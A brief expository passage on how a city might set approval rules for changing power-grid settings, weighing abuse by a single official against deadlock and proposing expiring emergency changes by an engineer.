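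It is harder to decide how many people must agree to change the settings. If one signature is enough, a mayor could cut power to a rival's district, but if every councillor must sign, any one of them could block the repair of an obvious fault. The city might let a single engineer make emergency changes that expire after a day unless the council confirms them. That would work only if the engineer could refuse the mayor without losing their job.
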